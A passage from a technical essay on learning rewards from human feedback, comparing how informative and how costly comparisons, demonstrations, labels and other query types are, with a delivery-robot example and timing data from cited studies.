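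Stop signals can also be interpreted in more than one way. In the hazard model, the teacher reacts to mistakes the robot has already made. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, assume instead that the teacher sees the robot's whole planned route and picks the best moment to end it. If the teacher stops the robot at step six, the stop is evidence against steps one to six under the hazard model, but mostly against the planned steps after six under Ghosal and colleagues' model.

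Even for comparisons, which question looks best can depend on the choice of model. In the Bradley-Terry model, a larger gap in return always makes the answer more reliable. In *Active Query Synthesis for Preference Learning*, Nadagouda, Ahad and colleagues (2026) argue that people also answer unreliably when two options are so different that they have little in common. In their model, a person has an ideal point and prefers whichever option is closer to it, but judges distances less accurately the further away the options are.

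Suppose a customer's ideal delivery time is either 11:00 or 13:00. Both models can be set to predict that the customer, asked to choose between those two times, answers correctly 92% of the time, so the question gives 0.61 bits. If the robot instead asks about 02:00 and 22:00, and return falls with the square of the distance from the ideal time, the Bradley-Terry model predicts an almost certain answer and a gain of 1 bit. Nadagouda and colleagues' model predicts that the customer picks the closer time 67% of the time, for a gain of 0.08 bits. The second prediction seems more plausible for someone who wants neither time. Nadagouda and colleagues' experiments measured how quickly agents learned on synthetic data, text summaries and a simulated robot, but did not directly test whether people's mistakes follow this pattern.

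### How often the teacher errs

A designer with the right model still needs the right value of β. Ghosal and colleagues found that overestimating the teacher's reliability does more harm than underestimating it. They proved that when the teacher gives a wrong answer, the probability of that answer under the true reward shrinks exponentially as the assumed β rises, so the agent becomes confident in the wrong reward.

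The delivery robot example shows why this is hard to undo. Suppose the teacher mistakenly picks the street locker over the street door. A robot that expects one error in ten still gives the truth a 10% chance and calculates that asking again would give it 0.21 bits. A robot that expects one error in a thousand gives the truth a 0.1% chance and calculates that asking again would give it only 0.01 bits, so it will probably never find the mistake. A robot that expects too many errors repeats questions unnecessarily, but it usually finds the right reward eventually. Ghosal and colleagues recommend choosing a low β when a good estimate isn't available.

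The damage also depends on the type of query. In one of Baur and colleagues' tests, MAVRL treated the teacher as highly reliable when one kind of answer was close to random. The agent that learned from all four kinds still scored at least 90 on every grid when the comparisons were near-random, but near-random demonstrations cut its score from 100 to 38 on one grid and from 100 to 50 on another. A likely reason is that the method lets a supposedly expert demonstration outweigh many other answers.

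The error level can even reverse which type is more informative. Ghosal and colleagues gave a simulated teacher the same β for every type of query. At high β demonstrations gave more information than comparisons, and at low β they gave less. To see how this happens, suppose the delivery robot could drive 1,000 different routes, of which only four end at one of the doors or lockers. Each of the customer's two wishes, in person or locker and street or courtyard, is worth one point. If we treat a demonstration as a single choice among all 1,000 routes, the gains are:

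| β | Comparison | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.53 bits | 0.10 bits |
| 5 | 0.94 bits | 1.80 bits |

At β = 2.2, the teacher would show one of the 996 useless routes 91% of the time. A comparison has only two options, and the robot can make sure that both are worth asking about. But a real person who picks the worse of two deliveries 10% of the time would surely not show a useless route 91% of the time. This suggests that comparisons and demonstrations should have separate β values.

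Ghosal and colleagues recommend estimating β separately for each query type by asking people to answer on behalf of a reward the researchers already know. For example, a designer could tell testers that the customer wants the courtyard locker and see how often they answer accordingly. In one study, seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five known rewards, using controls that made demonstrations difficult. Estimating β from these answers improved learning from demonstrations, and was especially helpful when the agent could choose which query type to request. An oracle has no human errors to measure, so the designer chooses its error level, which determines how many bits each query type is worth.

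### Prices that change during a run

If a benchmark charged for each query according to its current information gain, the price would keep changing. With a teacher who errs one time in ten, the first comparison between the street door and the street locker gives 0.53 bits and a repeat gives 0.21. The repeat would cost less than half as much, although it takes another 20 seconds of the teacher's time. Questions with no gain would be free. Two agents could also pay different prices for the same question because one had already learned more.

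The designer would also need to know what each agent believes. The delivery robot has a list of eight probabilities, but a language model has no such list to read. The designer could instead calculate the gains for a reference learner that starts every run with the same beliefs, and publish one fixed figure for each query type. That figure would be the same for every agent, but it would overstate the value of most queries late in a run.

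Bıyık and colleagues measure gain and cost separately, and their robot asks the question with the highest gain minus cost. The cost might reflect how long the answer takes. The robot stops when no question's gain exceeds its cost. They prove that this is the right time to stop, because the expected gain from a question can't grow, on average, as other answers come in. If a second of the teacher's time costs 0.02 bits, a 20-second comparison costs 0.4 bits. The delivery robot would then ask about the street door and the street locker once, for an expected gain of 0.53 bits, but would not ask again, because the expected gain would be only 0.21 bits.

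## When more information does not help the agent

Bits measure how much an answer narrows down the reward, but a benchmark measures the agent's return. For example, once the delivery robot has seen a demonstration, asking about lateness would give it 1 more bit but wouldn't change today's delivery.

### The value of an answer

The *value of information* is the expected rise in return from acting after an answer instead of without it. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, set out the standard calculation. Let V(b) be the highest return the agent can expect if it acts on its beliefs b. Then

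value = average of V(beliefs after the answer) − V(beliefs now)

The formula averages over the possible answers, and the agent should ask only if the query's value exceeds its price. If the agent's model of the answers is right, the value can't be negative, because the agent can ignore the answer. The formula leaves out any reward a mentor earns during a handover.

Suppose again that the robot earns one point for getting door or locker right and one for getting street or courtyard right. If it doesn't ask, every route earns 1 point on average. A comparison between the street door and the street locker settles one of the two wishes and raises the average to 1.5 points, while a demonstration raises it to 2.

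| Query, if the teacher never errs | Gain | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Label on a late delivery to the street door | 0.54 bits | 0.25 points |
| Label on the same delivery, on time | 0.81 bits | 0.5 points |
| Comparison, street door or street locker | 1 bit | 0.5 points |
| Any answer that settles only lateness | 1 bit | 0 points |
| Demonstration | 2 bits | 1 point |

The on-time label gives fewer bits than the comparison but is worth just as much. After a thumbs up, which happens a quarter of the time, the robot earns 2 points. After a thumbs down, it should use the courtyard locker, which earns 4/3 points on average. The robot therefore averages 1.5 points overall, the same as with the comparison.

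The value of information also depends on the stakes, which a measure in bits leaves out. Dong and colleagues tested this with language models playing two versions of Twenty Questions, where the model had to pick the right animal out of 100 for 1 point or the right disease out of 15 for 10 points. There is more uncertainty about the animal but more to gain from asking about the disease. A common rule, to keep asking until the model's confidence passes a threshold, treats both versions alike. At a fee of 0.01 per question, the best such threshold scored 11.49, while an agent that estimated the value of each question scored 14.14. Across all their tasks and fees, the value-based agent matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 cases.

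### When the last bit starts to matter

Suppose that roadworks make every delivery to the street door five minutes late, while the street locker is still on time. Lateness subtracts 0.2 points if the customer hardly minds and 1.8 points if they mind a lot. A robot whose demonstration showed the street door can expect 1 point from either option. Asking how much the customer minds would raise that to 1.4 points, so the question is now worth 0.4 points. Before the roadworks it was worth nothing, although it gave the same 1 bit of information.

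Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, argue that choosing questions for their information gain is wasteful because it uses queries to distinguish between the many rewards that lead to the same behaviour. The method also ignores where the agent will later use what it learned. For instance, people may give feedback in a simulator to a robot that will then work in a real home.

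Their alternative measures how closely two rewards agree on what the designer cares about, such as how they rank a set of behaviours. The agent picks the question that should bring the rewards it still considers possible into closest agreement. After a demonstration, the delivery robot has nothing left to ask if the measure compares only the best routes on today's streets, but it asks about lateness if the measure covers the streets with roadworks. In tests that included a simulated assistive robot and language data, Ellis and colleagues report results up to 85% better than information gain at learning rewards that carried over to new settings. However, the method requires someone to know in advance what the new setting will look like.

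### Paying to see a reward

Krueger and colleagues gave this trade-off an early formal treatment, in which an agent pays a fixed cost c each time it wants to see its reward. They start with an agent that chooses again and again among several options, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. The agent tries to minimise its *regret*:

regret = expected sum over all rounds of (μ* − Rₜ + c·Qₜ)

Here μ* is the average reward of the best option, Rₜ is the reward the agent earns in round t, and Qₜ is 1 if the agent queries that reward and 0 if it doesn't. An agent with no regret would pick the best option in every round and never query a reward.

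The best strategy is to query for some number of rounds and then never again. The agent learns nothing in a round without a query, and it then has fewer rounds left in which to use new knowledge. So if a query wasn't worth making in one round, it won't be worth making in the next.

The difficult part is deciding when to stop asking. The obvious rule, stopping when the value of one more answer falls below its price, usually makes the agent stop too early, because a single answer rarely changes which option looks best.

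Suppose the delivery robot is 95% sure that the customer wants a locker, and each answer independently has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the teacher says "in person" once, the robot is still 68% sure of the locker and goes there anyway. One answer is therefore worth nothing, although it gives 0.12 bits of information. If the teacher says "in person" twice, the robot is only 19% sure of the locker and switches. Asking twice raises the expected return by 0.031 points per delivery, or 3.1 points over 100 deliveries, which is more than the 1 point deducted for two queries at 0.5 points each. But a robot that looks only one query ahead will never ask the first question. Dong and colleagues' agent also looks one query ahead, so it could make the same mistake.

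Krueger and colleagues address this by estimating how many queries in a row it would take to change the agent's choice, and querying only if the total fee is small enough compared with the expected loss from settling now. In simulations of 10,000 rounds with fees of 2 and 50, this rule never quite beat the other methods, but its results depended less on the fee.

They then turned to tasks with many steps, in which the agent can't avoid some places. In their "long-Y" environment, the agent goes down a corridor that forks at the end. It has to pass through the corridor, so knowing the rewards there can't improve its choices, and only the two end points are worth querying. To find such places, the agent compares the returns it would expect with and without knowing the reward at a place. The number of times it queries there is proportional to the difference between these returns and to the number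 of episodes left, and inversely proportional to the fee.

Agents that used this estimate did better in the long-Y because they didn't query in the corridor. In a plain chain of ten steps with a reward only at the end, they earned higher returns than agents that used simulations to decide how often to query, but they queried so much more that they scored worse overall. Krueger and colleagues describe these experiments as preliminary, and the long-Y was built to show the estimate's advantage. Still, an agent that valued queries only by how many bits of information they provide would have no reason to skip the corridor.

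### When one type of query is better for every decision

The value of a query depends on the decision the agent faces. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) describes two ways to handle this. We can measure a query's value for one fixed decision, or look for a ranking that holds for every decision.

The statistician David Blackwell studied the second approach. In *Comparison of Experiments* (1951), an "experiment" is any source of evidence about an unknown fact, so each type of query counts as one. Experiment A is at least as informative as experiment B if, for every decision, a person can do at least as well with A as with B. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone who has seen the result of A could simulate a result of B, with the right probabilities, without knowing the fact. He also proved the converse, that A is at least as informative only if B can be simulated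 in this way, but at first only for facts with two possibilities. In *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (1953), he proved the equivalence in a way that also covers experiments with infinitely many possible results.

Economists call an information source Q a *garbling* of another source P if Q can be simulated from P. *Learning from a Mixture of Information Sources* (2026) states the theorem in these terms: every decision maker who updates beliefs correctly does at least as well with P as with Q if and only if Q is a garbling of P. The "if" direction holds because a person with P can simulate Q and then do whatever they would have done with Q.

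QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has an example that can be read as a comparison with a "can't tell" option. If the customer prefers the first delivery, the teacher says "first" 60% of the time, "can't tell" 30% and "second" 10%. If the customer prefers the second, the figures for "first" and "second" swap. A robot can turn this into a forced choice by tossing a coin whenever the teacher says "can't tell", which gives the right answer 75% of the time. It can't recover the teacher's original answers from the forced choices, because they don't show which ones were coin tosses. Allowing "can't tell" is therefore at least as good for every decision as making the teacher guess.

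In the same way, a demonstration from a perfect teacher is more informative than a comparison between the street door and the street locker, because the robot can work out from the demonstration how the teacher would have answered. It can also work out the label on an on-time delivery, but not the label on a late one, because the demonstration gives no information about lateness. If the only decision were whether to risk being late, only the label on a late delivery would help, even though the demonstration gives nearly four times as many bits.

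The on-time label and the comparison can't be simulated from each other, so which one is better depends on the task:

| Task | Label on the street door | Comparison, door or locker | Demonstration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver anywhere, one point per wish | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Only the courtyard is open, one point for choosing door or locker correctly | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Street door or back to the depot: +1 if the street door meets both wishes, −1 if not, 0 for the depot | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |

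One query ranks above another in Blackwell's ordering if it is better for every decision. As QuantEcon explains, the higher-ranked query also reduces every reasonable measure of uncertainty, including entropy, by at least as much. But a query can give more bits of information and still be worse for some decisions. Suppose the teacher's comparisons are wrong 10% of the time and demonstrations 20% of the time, with each wrong route equally likely. The demonstration gives 0.96 bits and the comparison 0.53, but when only the courtyard is open, the comparison leads to the right choice 90% of the time and the demonstration only 87%. The demonstration is better for every decision only if its error rate is at most 15%.

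Blackwell also showed that the ordering carries over to several independent answers. If one demonstration beats one comparison, five demonstrations beat five comparisons. This still doesn't give a price ratio, because the theorem doesn't determine whether five demonstrations beat six or sixty comparisons.

### What no number of answers can settle

For some questions, no amount of one kind of query can replace another. However many demonstrations the robot sees on today's streets, it will never learn how much the customer minds lateness. But it can learn this from a single comparison between a late delivery to the right place and an on-time delivery to a worse one.

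In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out these limits for several types of answer. For each type, they group together rewards that would produce exactly the same answers, so no learner can tell them apart even with unlimited data. This does no harm if every reward in a group leads to the same best behaviour on the task at hand.

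Demonstrations by a flawless expert rule out fewer possible reward functions than almost any other type of feedback studied. But the remaining ambiguity doesn't matter if the agent only has to act well in the environment where the expert gave the demonstrations.

Comparisons by a flawless teacher have a different limitation: they show which of two outcomes is better but not by how much. Suppose a customer prefers a hand delivery to a locker, and a locker to a missed delivery. One route leads to a hand delivery half the time and a missed delivery otherwise, while another always reaches the locker. The right choice depends on how much better each outcome is than the next, but a flawless teacher gives the same answers whatever the sizes of those differences.

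A teacher who makes mistakes can be more useful here than one who doesn't. In the Bradley-Terry model, people err more often when two options are close in value. If the teacher picks hand delivery over the locker 90% of the time, and the locker over a missed delivery only 60% of the time, the first gap in value is about 5.4 times as large as the second, and the gamble is worth taking. The mistakes remove nearly half a bit of information per answer, but they can eventually reveal something that perfect answers never would. Skalse and colleagues warn that this depends heavily on the exact pattern of mistakes and on having unlimited answers. It probably can't be relied on with real people.

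A change of environment can turn harmless gaps into serious ones. For example, a lift might take the robot to the right floor nine times in ten. If the right floor is worth 1 point and the wrong floor −1, pressing the button earns 0.8 on average. It also earns 0.8 if the right floor is worth 0 and the wrong floor 8. An expert who presses the button under one reward would also press it under the other. If the lift then starts going to the wrong floor half the time, pressing the button earns an average of 0 under the first reward and 4 under the second.

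Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this. If a type of answer reveals only the average reward of each move, or something calculable from those averages, the learned reward can take any value wherever the new environment works differently. The result assumes that the reward depends on where a move leads as well as on the move itself. Comparisons of short clips can avoid the problem in the lift, because each clip shows which floor the robot reached.

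Mixing query types helps when each type can teach the agent something the other can't. But Skalse and colleagues found that most types leave similar gaps in what the agent can learn within a single environment, and they suggest collecting answers in several environments instead. For example, a second demonstration given on the day of the roadworks would teach the delivery robot something it couldn't learn from any number of demonstrations on ordinary days.

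### Regret as a reason to stop asking

Unlimited data shows what a type of answer could eventually establish, but a benchmark has to measure what a few answers achieve. In *Learner and Teacher Perspectives on Learning Rewards*, Larian, Belsare and colleagues measured both for comparisons, corrections, demonstrations and stop signals.

They began with a small grid where the reward was a weighted sum of two features. Each answer rules out some combinations of weights, and the combinations that survive form a region. The smaller the region, the less doubt remains about the reward. They then gave a simulated robot a limited number of answers, up to 15 demonstrations or 40 of any other type, and tracked both its uncertainty and how much return it might be losing. The rankings were different each time:

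| Measure | Best to worst |
|---|---|
| Region left open by the full set of possible answers | Comparisons, corrections, demonstrations, stops |
| Uncertainty after a limited number of answers | Demonstrations, comparisons, corrections, stops |
| Possible loss of return after a limited number of answers | Demonstrations, corrections, comparisons, stops |

Demonstrations rise from third place to first because of the amount of data. Comparing every pair of behaviours eventually ranks them all, which a demonstration can't do. But a single demonstration ranks one behaviour at or above all the others, and four demonstrations were enough to bring the possible loss close to zero.

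The last two rows rank comparisons and corrections in opposite orders. With a limited number of answers, comparisons gave the robot more information about the reward, but corrections led to better behaviour sooner. Larian and colleagues suggest that corrections do well in tasks where the robot has to reach a goal. The evidence comes from one simulated grid, averaged over 20 runs, so the order may not hold elsewhere. But it shows that ranking query types by information can give a different order from ranking them by results.

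They also compared two rules for deciding when the robot has had enough feedback. One stops when the robot has removed a set share of its uncertainty. The other uses normalised regret:

normalised regret = (best return − robot's return) / (best return − return from random behaviour)

A score of 0 means the robot behaves perfectly, and 1 means it does no better than chance. The robot doesn't know the true reward, so it draws many possible rewards from its current beliefs and calculates its regret under each. It stops when its regret is below a chosen limit for, say, 95% of them.

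After a demonstration, the delivery robot has removed 2 of its 3 bits of uncertainty about the reward. If the uncertainty rule required it to remove 90%, the robot would keep asking. Under the regret rule, it would stop, because the demonstrated route is best under both remaining rewards. With roadworks, the robot would keep asking under the regret rule, because either option has an even chance of being the wrong one.

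In the experiments, the regret rule was better than the uncertainty rule at detecting when the robot had enough feedback, for all four types of feedback. For stop signals, though, it still scored only 0.05 out of 1, while a simpler rule based on whether the learning had settled scored 0.07. The regret rule also requires calculating the best behaviour for every reward it samples, which is easy on a small grid but could be very slow in a realistic task.

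### Six types of feedback on ten tasks

Metz and colleagues tested a wider range of tasks, using six simulated walking or swimming bodies, one robot arm and three driving tasks. For each type of feedback, an oracle gave 10,000 answers, mostly about clips of up to 50 steps. They trained a reward model on these answers, then used it to train an agent.

Two of the six types are new here. In a *description*, the teacher scores a group of similar moments, such as those when the robot leans forward at speed. In a *descriptive preference*, the teacher picks the better of two such groups.

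| Type | Match between learned and true reward | What it achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | Mostly high, but fell clearly when answers were noisy | Competitive with 10,000 answers, noticeably worse with fewer |
| Comparison | Mostly high, but fell clearly when answers were noisy | Matched or beaten by other types, but held up relatively well with few answers |
| Demonstration | Low, and changed less with noise | Best on the swimming task, near expert level on the humanoid |
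| Correction | Low | Some noise occasionally helped, but it was the weakest type in an early trial |
| Description | Mostly high, and the most stable under noise | Among the best on most tasks, noticeably worse with fewer answers |
| Descriptive preference | Mostly high | Among the best on most tasks |

On three tasks, training on some types of feedback matched the expert. On others, such as the swimmer and the four-legged "ant", all six types did clearly worse than training on the true reward.

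As the last two columns show, Metz and colleagues found a surprisingly weak link between how closely a learned reward matched the true one and how much return the agent earned. On the ant, the match was high but the agent did poorly. On the humanoid, the match was low, especially for demonstrations, but the agent still came close to the expert. The match is a measure of knowledge similar to bits, though not the same, and it did not reliably predict the agent's return.

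The success of descriptions should be interpreted with some caution. The program sorted the clips' moments, up to 500,000 of them, into 10,000 groups of about 50, and the oracle gave the exact average reward of each group, so its answers covered the whole collection. A person would find it much harder to score an averaged moment that never happened, and Metz and colleagues acknowledge that collecting descriptions from people would be difficult. Using equal counts also means treating a 50-step demonstration as the same amount of feedback as the score of one group.

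### What this means for a price based on information

If a benchmark charged by the bit, a demonstration from a perfect teacher would always cost twice as much as a comparison between door and locker. But the demonstration is worth twice as much as the comparison in one of the three delivery tasks above, the same in another, and infinitely more in the third, so no fixed price ratio fits them all. Charging by the bit would also make careless teachers cheaper, because their answers carry less information, even though their time costs just as much.

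Charging for value instead of bits would defeat the purpose of the benchmark. A helpful answer raises the agent's return, so the score already includes its benefit. If the price equalled the value, the two would cancel out on average, and an agent that knew exactly what to ask would score no better than one that never asked.

The values of individual queries also can't be added up to get their combined value. In the depot task, learning only whether the customer wants door or locker is worth nothing, and so is learning only whether they want street or courtyard, but learning both is worth 0.25 points. A price list based on the value of single answers would set both prices at zero.

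A designer can still measure the value of each type of answer by giving a reference learner one type at a time and recording how much its return rises on each task. These values can be published alongside the prices. The designer should also tell agents beforehand if the benchmark will test them in a changed environment. Otherwise, an agent that sensibly skips the question about lateness will lose points when the roadworks start.

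## Measuring what an answer costs a person

If neither bits nor value works as a price, the designer can base the price on what an answer costs the teacher. The answer times for the delivery robot, such as 20 seconds for a comparison and 60 for a demonstration, are invented. Anyone running the benchmark with real people would have to measure them.

### A timing pilot

The simplest method is a small pilot in which the same people answer every type of query about the same tasks. If one group gave comparisons and another gave demonstrations, the second group might take longer just because its members were slower.

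People also speed up with practice and slow down when they are tired, so the order has to vary. Four orders are enough for four types of query:

| Group | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Label | Comparison | Handover | Demonstration |
| 2 | Comparison | Demonstration | Label | Handover |
| 3 | Demonstration | Handover | Comparison | Label |
| 4 | Handover | Label | Demonstration | Comparison |

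Every type appears once in each position and directly follows every other type once. The designer randomly assigns equal numbers of people to the groups. Koppol and colleagues went further and used all 24 possible orders of their four types, which works out at three people per order on each of their two tasks.

Nobody should answer two types of query about the same delivery, because the second time they would already know the streets. The designer can divide the deliveries into four similar sets and rotate which set goes with which type of query, so that each person sees every set once and each set is used with every type. With four orders of query types and four rotations, 16 people cover each combination once.

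Varying the order of query types doesn't remove fatigue. In *Low-Burden LLM-Based Preference Learning*, Shankar, Ding and Gao (2026) asked ten adults with paralysis to tell a kitchen robot their preferences through a questionnaire, through comparisons of videos, and in their own words. One participant went straight from the comparisons to the own-words method, still exhausted, and rated it so poorly that the group's average effort and frustration for that method rose above the questionnaire's. Without that participant, both averages were below the questionnaire's. Running each type of query on a separate day would probably prevent this.

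### Reading, answering, waiting and training

The pilot should record four durations separately. Two of these are *reading*, the time a person spends looking at the material (a text, map or clip), and *answering*, which starts with the first click or movement of the controls. The boundary is blurred because people look at the material again while they answer, but the split shows how much time they could save if several queries shared the same material.

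*Waiting* is time when the teacher is on duty but can't answer, for example while someone puts objects back in place for the next attempt. *Mulligan* (2026) counts robot time as the length of the recorded movements, which leaves out resets, object placement and pauses. On a cable-routing task, the whole session took about three times as long as the recordings. At that rate, a one-minute demonstration would take up three minutes of a person's time.

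*Training* happens once per person, so its cost per query falls as that person answers more queries. Suppose the delivery robot's controls take ten minutes to learn and comparisons take one minute of practice. If each person answers 20 queries of each type, training adds 30 seconds to a demonstration and 3 seconds to a comparison, and the price ratio rises from 3 to 3.9. At 200 queries of each type, the ratio is 3.1. Training can also affect the answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025), researchers taught people rules for comparing clips. One rule had no effect on people's choices when they also had to learn a second game, and the researchers suspect that the extra learning tired them.

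### Median, mean and spread

Answer times usually have a long tail. In *CMI-RewardBench* (2026), people compared pieces of music and listened to each piece for a median of 13.5 seconds but a mean of 22.8, even after the researchers removed eight records of more than 500 seconds. The median better describes an ordinary query, but the total time should be calculated from the mean. At the mean, 10,000 listens take 63 hours, whereas using the median would give 37.5. A pilot should therefore report the mean, the median and the spread, such as the range that covers the middle half of the times.

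A measure of answering time also needs a rule for interruptions. *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) subtracts idle pauses of more than 30 seconds and keeps the rest of the answer, which seems better than discarding the whole answer.

To price a demonstration relative to a comparison, the designer can divide each person's median time for a demonstration by their median time for a comparison, then take the median of these ratios across people. A slow reader is slow at both, so much of the difference between people cancels out.

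### Two earlier studies of summaries

The most detailed timings come from people who wrote and judged summaries in 2021 and 2023, when language models were much weaker and the texts they produced were often short. Wu and colleagues, whose reading and comparison times appeared earlier, estimated that writing a summary of a passage (a demonstration) took 4 minutes on top of the 2.5 minutes of reading. The ratio between demonstrations and comparisons depends on how people share the reading:

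| Reading | Demonstration | Comparison | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reading per answer | 6.5 min | 4.0 min | 1.6 |
| Three comparisons per reading, estimated | 6.5 min | 2.3 min | 2.8 |
| Three comparisons per reading, measured | 6.5 min | 1.8 min | 3.6 |

Sharing a passage among several demonstrations helped less. Wu and colleagues briefly had people write several summaries of the same passage, but stopped because the summaries were too similar.

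With longer material, reading takes up nearly all the time. Wu and colleagues' workers needed over 12 hours to read a book and over an hour to summarise it. If comparing two summaries took ten minutes, a comparison would take about 12 hours in total and a demonstration about 13, so the two should have almost the same price unless people share the reading.

In *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale*, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2023) timed three tasks on Reddit posts. On average, comparing two summaries took 61.5 seconds, writing a comment on the main fault of a third summary took 182.5 seconds, and writing an ideal summary took 195.5 seconds. The ideal summary, which is a demonstration, therefore took 3.2 times as long as a comparison.

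Two features of the study make that ratio uncertain. The same worker did all three tasks for a given post, so the time for the later tasks may not include reading the full post. The researchers also dropped every answer that took less than 20 seconds or more than 420 seconds. The lower limit probably removed mostly quick comparisons and the upper limit mostly slow summaries, so the true ratio may be higher than 3.2.

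### Learning per hour

These times matter most when we combine them with what the agent learned. Wu and colleagues trained one set of models on demonstrations alone and another on half as many demonstrations plus about the same number of comparisons. At 6.5 minutes per demonstration and 1.8 per comparison, the human time works out as follows:

| Training answers | Human time | Quality of summaries |
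|---|---|---|
| 10,000 demonstrations | 1,083 hours | Baseline |
| 5,000 demonstrations and 5,000 comparisons | 692 hours | About the same as the baseline |
| 20,000 demonstrations | 2,167 hours | Slightly above the baseline |
| 10,000 demonstrations and 10,000 comparisons | 1,383 hours | Clearly better than 20,000 demonstrations |

After the first 5,000 demonstrations, 150 hours of comparisons improved the summaries as much as 542 hours of further demonstrations. Yet Wu and colleagues point out that a comparison gives less than 1 bit of information, while a demonstration could give thousands. Every model that learned from comparisons had already learned to summarise from demonstrations, so the result doesn't show that comparisons could replace the first demonstrations.

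In Scheurer and colleagues' study, one model was trained on 5,000 ideal summaries and another on 5,000 summaries that a language model had revised using the written comments. The first beat human summaries 28.9% of the time and the second 31.3%. The gap is small relative to the 1.7-point margin of error on each figure, but the comments were also slightly quicker to write. Comparisons took a third of the time and did better than both. The researchers used them to train a reward model that picked the best of 64 drafts, which saved human time but used more computing time for every summary.

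*Beyond Labels* (2026) shows how an advantage per query can disappear when we count seconds. Its researchers timed people as they either picked the most positive word from a list or ranked the whole list, and fitted a formula for each, where n is the number of words:

picking: 4.01 + 0.63n seconds

ranking: −0.32 + 4.41n seconds

Picking from four words takes a person 6.5 seconds, and ranking them takes 17.3. In simulations based on recorded human ratings, a program needed about 500 picks or 196 rankings to classify words with 75% accuracy. Ranking required far fewer queries but about the same human time, roughly 57 minutes compared with 54 for picking.

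The formula is also inconsistent with the earlier report that ordering four images takes about as long as ordering two. Ranking four words took twice as long as ranking two, perhaps because people had to read every word and mark where the positive words began.

### Timings from 2025 and 2026

In more recent studies, the ratio of rating time to comparison time varies widely by task. *Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments* (2026) found that rating a caption and comparing two captions each took about ten seconds, because people spent most of that time reading. It contrasts this with a study of art, where a rating took 27 seconds and a comparison took 10.

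Asking people for the reasons behind a judgment can add a little time or a lot. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), people took 419 seconds to compare two long answers to a difficult question. Marking specific passages as well brought the total to 455 seconds, only 9% more, and yielded about ten training pairs instead of one. In *PERSONAJUDGE*, 21 people made judgments in under a minute each, then took about five times as long to explain each one aloud.

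| Task | Quicker query | Slower query | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions (*Modeling Image-Caption Rating from Comparative Judgments*) | Comparison, 10 s | Rating, 10 s | 1 |
| Art (cited in the same paper) | Comparison, 10 s | Rating, 27 s | 2.7 |
| Four words (*Beyond Labels*) | Picking one, 6.5 s | Ranking all, 17.3 s | 2.7 |
| Long answers (*Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*) | Comparison, 419 s | Comparison with marked passages, 455 s | 1.1 |
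| Judgments with reasons (*PERSONAJUDGE*) | Judgment, 56–57 s | Spoken reasons, 4.6–5.1 min | 5 |

The time for a plain comparison varies even more. *Interactive Multi-Objective Probabilistic Preference Learning with Soft and Hard Bounds* (2025) assigned effort units to each type of feedback, with a comparison as one unit, and then timed people to check the numbers. A comparison took 2.8 seconds on average. The comparison of long answers took 150 times as long. Because the times differ this much, a designer can't copy the price of "one comparison" from another benchmark.

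### When a comparison takes longer than a demonstration

In the summary studies, demonstrations always took longer than comparisons. Koppol and colleagues found the opposite in their spacecraft-landing game. Each participant in the game or the image-captioning task gave thumbs labels, comparisons and demonstrations. Participants also marked the best part of a flight in the game, or the part of an image that best supported a caption in the captioning task.

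In the landing game, comparisons took significantly longer than demonstrations, probably because a comparison meant watching two videos of flights, while a demonstration meant flying once. People also preferred demonstrations to any other type of query. With captions, the times for comparisons and demonstrations did not differ significantly.

Koppol and colleagues measured mental effort in two ways. Participants rated it on a nine-point scale, and they also had to press a key whenever a circle on the screen turned pink. Slower reactions suggest that the main task is taking up more of a person's attention. The two measures disagreed:

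| Task | Highest felt effort | Slowest reactions |
|---|---|---|
| Landing game | Marking the best part | Demonstrations, significantly slower than thumbs labels |
| Captions | Marking the supporting part | Every other type, since reactions were fastest while marking |

The researchers suggest that unknown factors may affect how hard a task feels. They also note that people spent longer on tasks that felt hard, so they had more chances to respond to the circle. A designer who priced effort would rank the prices differently depending on the measure.

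### Charging for minutes

Minutes are a useful unit because a program can log them, other researchers can repeat the measurement, and the times for separate queries can be added together. Readers can multiply the total by a local wage to convert it to money.

Measuring an answer only by the time it takes counts a minute of relaxed watching the same as a minute of hard concentration, and makes a careless teacher who answers quickly look efficient. Suppose the delivery robot's teacher picks the wrong delivery one time in ten. Asking three such people and taking the majority would cut the error rate to 2.8%, but would take 60 seconds of human time, as long as a demonstration.

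Adding a surcharge for errors to every query would still be a mistake. A wrong answer already lowers the agent's return, so the surcharge would penalize the agent twice for the same error. If the benchmark itself uses three people to produce one answer, it should charge for all three. Otherwise, it should charge for the time used and publish the error rate next to the price.

### Charging for effort

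The usual measure of effort is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a questionnaire on mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, performance, effort and frustration. It can reveal differences in effort that response times don't show. Shankar and colleagues' participants took 6 minutes 16 seconds to give feedback in their own words and 4 minutes 10 seconds to fill in a questionnaire about their preferences, but they rated the slower method as less demanding mentally and physically.

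The comparisons were by far the most tiring. Covering every pair would have taken 153 comparisons, but the participants completed only about 41 before the researchers stopped them at 30 minutes to prevent extreme fatigue. At that pace, about 44 seconds per comparison, the full set would have taken almost two hours.

Physical effort can differ sharply between query types. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) studied people teaching a robot arm to carry a mug of coffee. Physical demand averaged 3.8 for people who compared simulated movements and 31.7 for people who demonstrated by guiding the arm with their hands. Overall workload was 17.4 for comparisons and 24.2 for demonstrations, a difference that was not statistically significant. Most of that difference came from physical demand. Without that item, the scores were 20.1 and 22.7. Each group had only 12 people,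 and the demonstration scores came from an earlier study with different participants.

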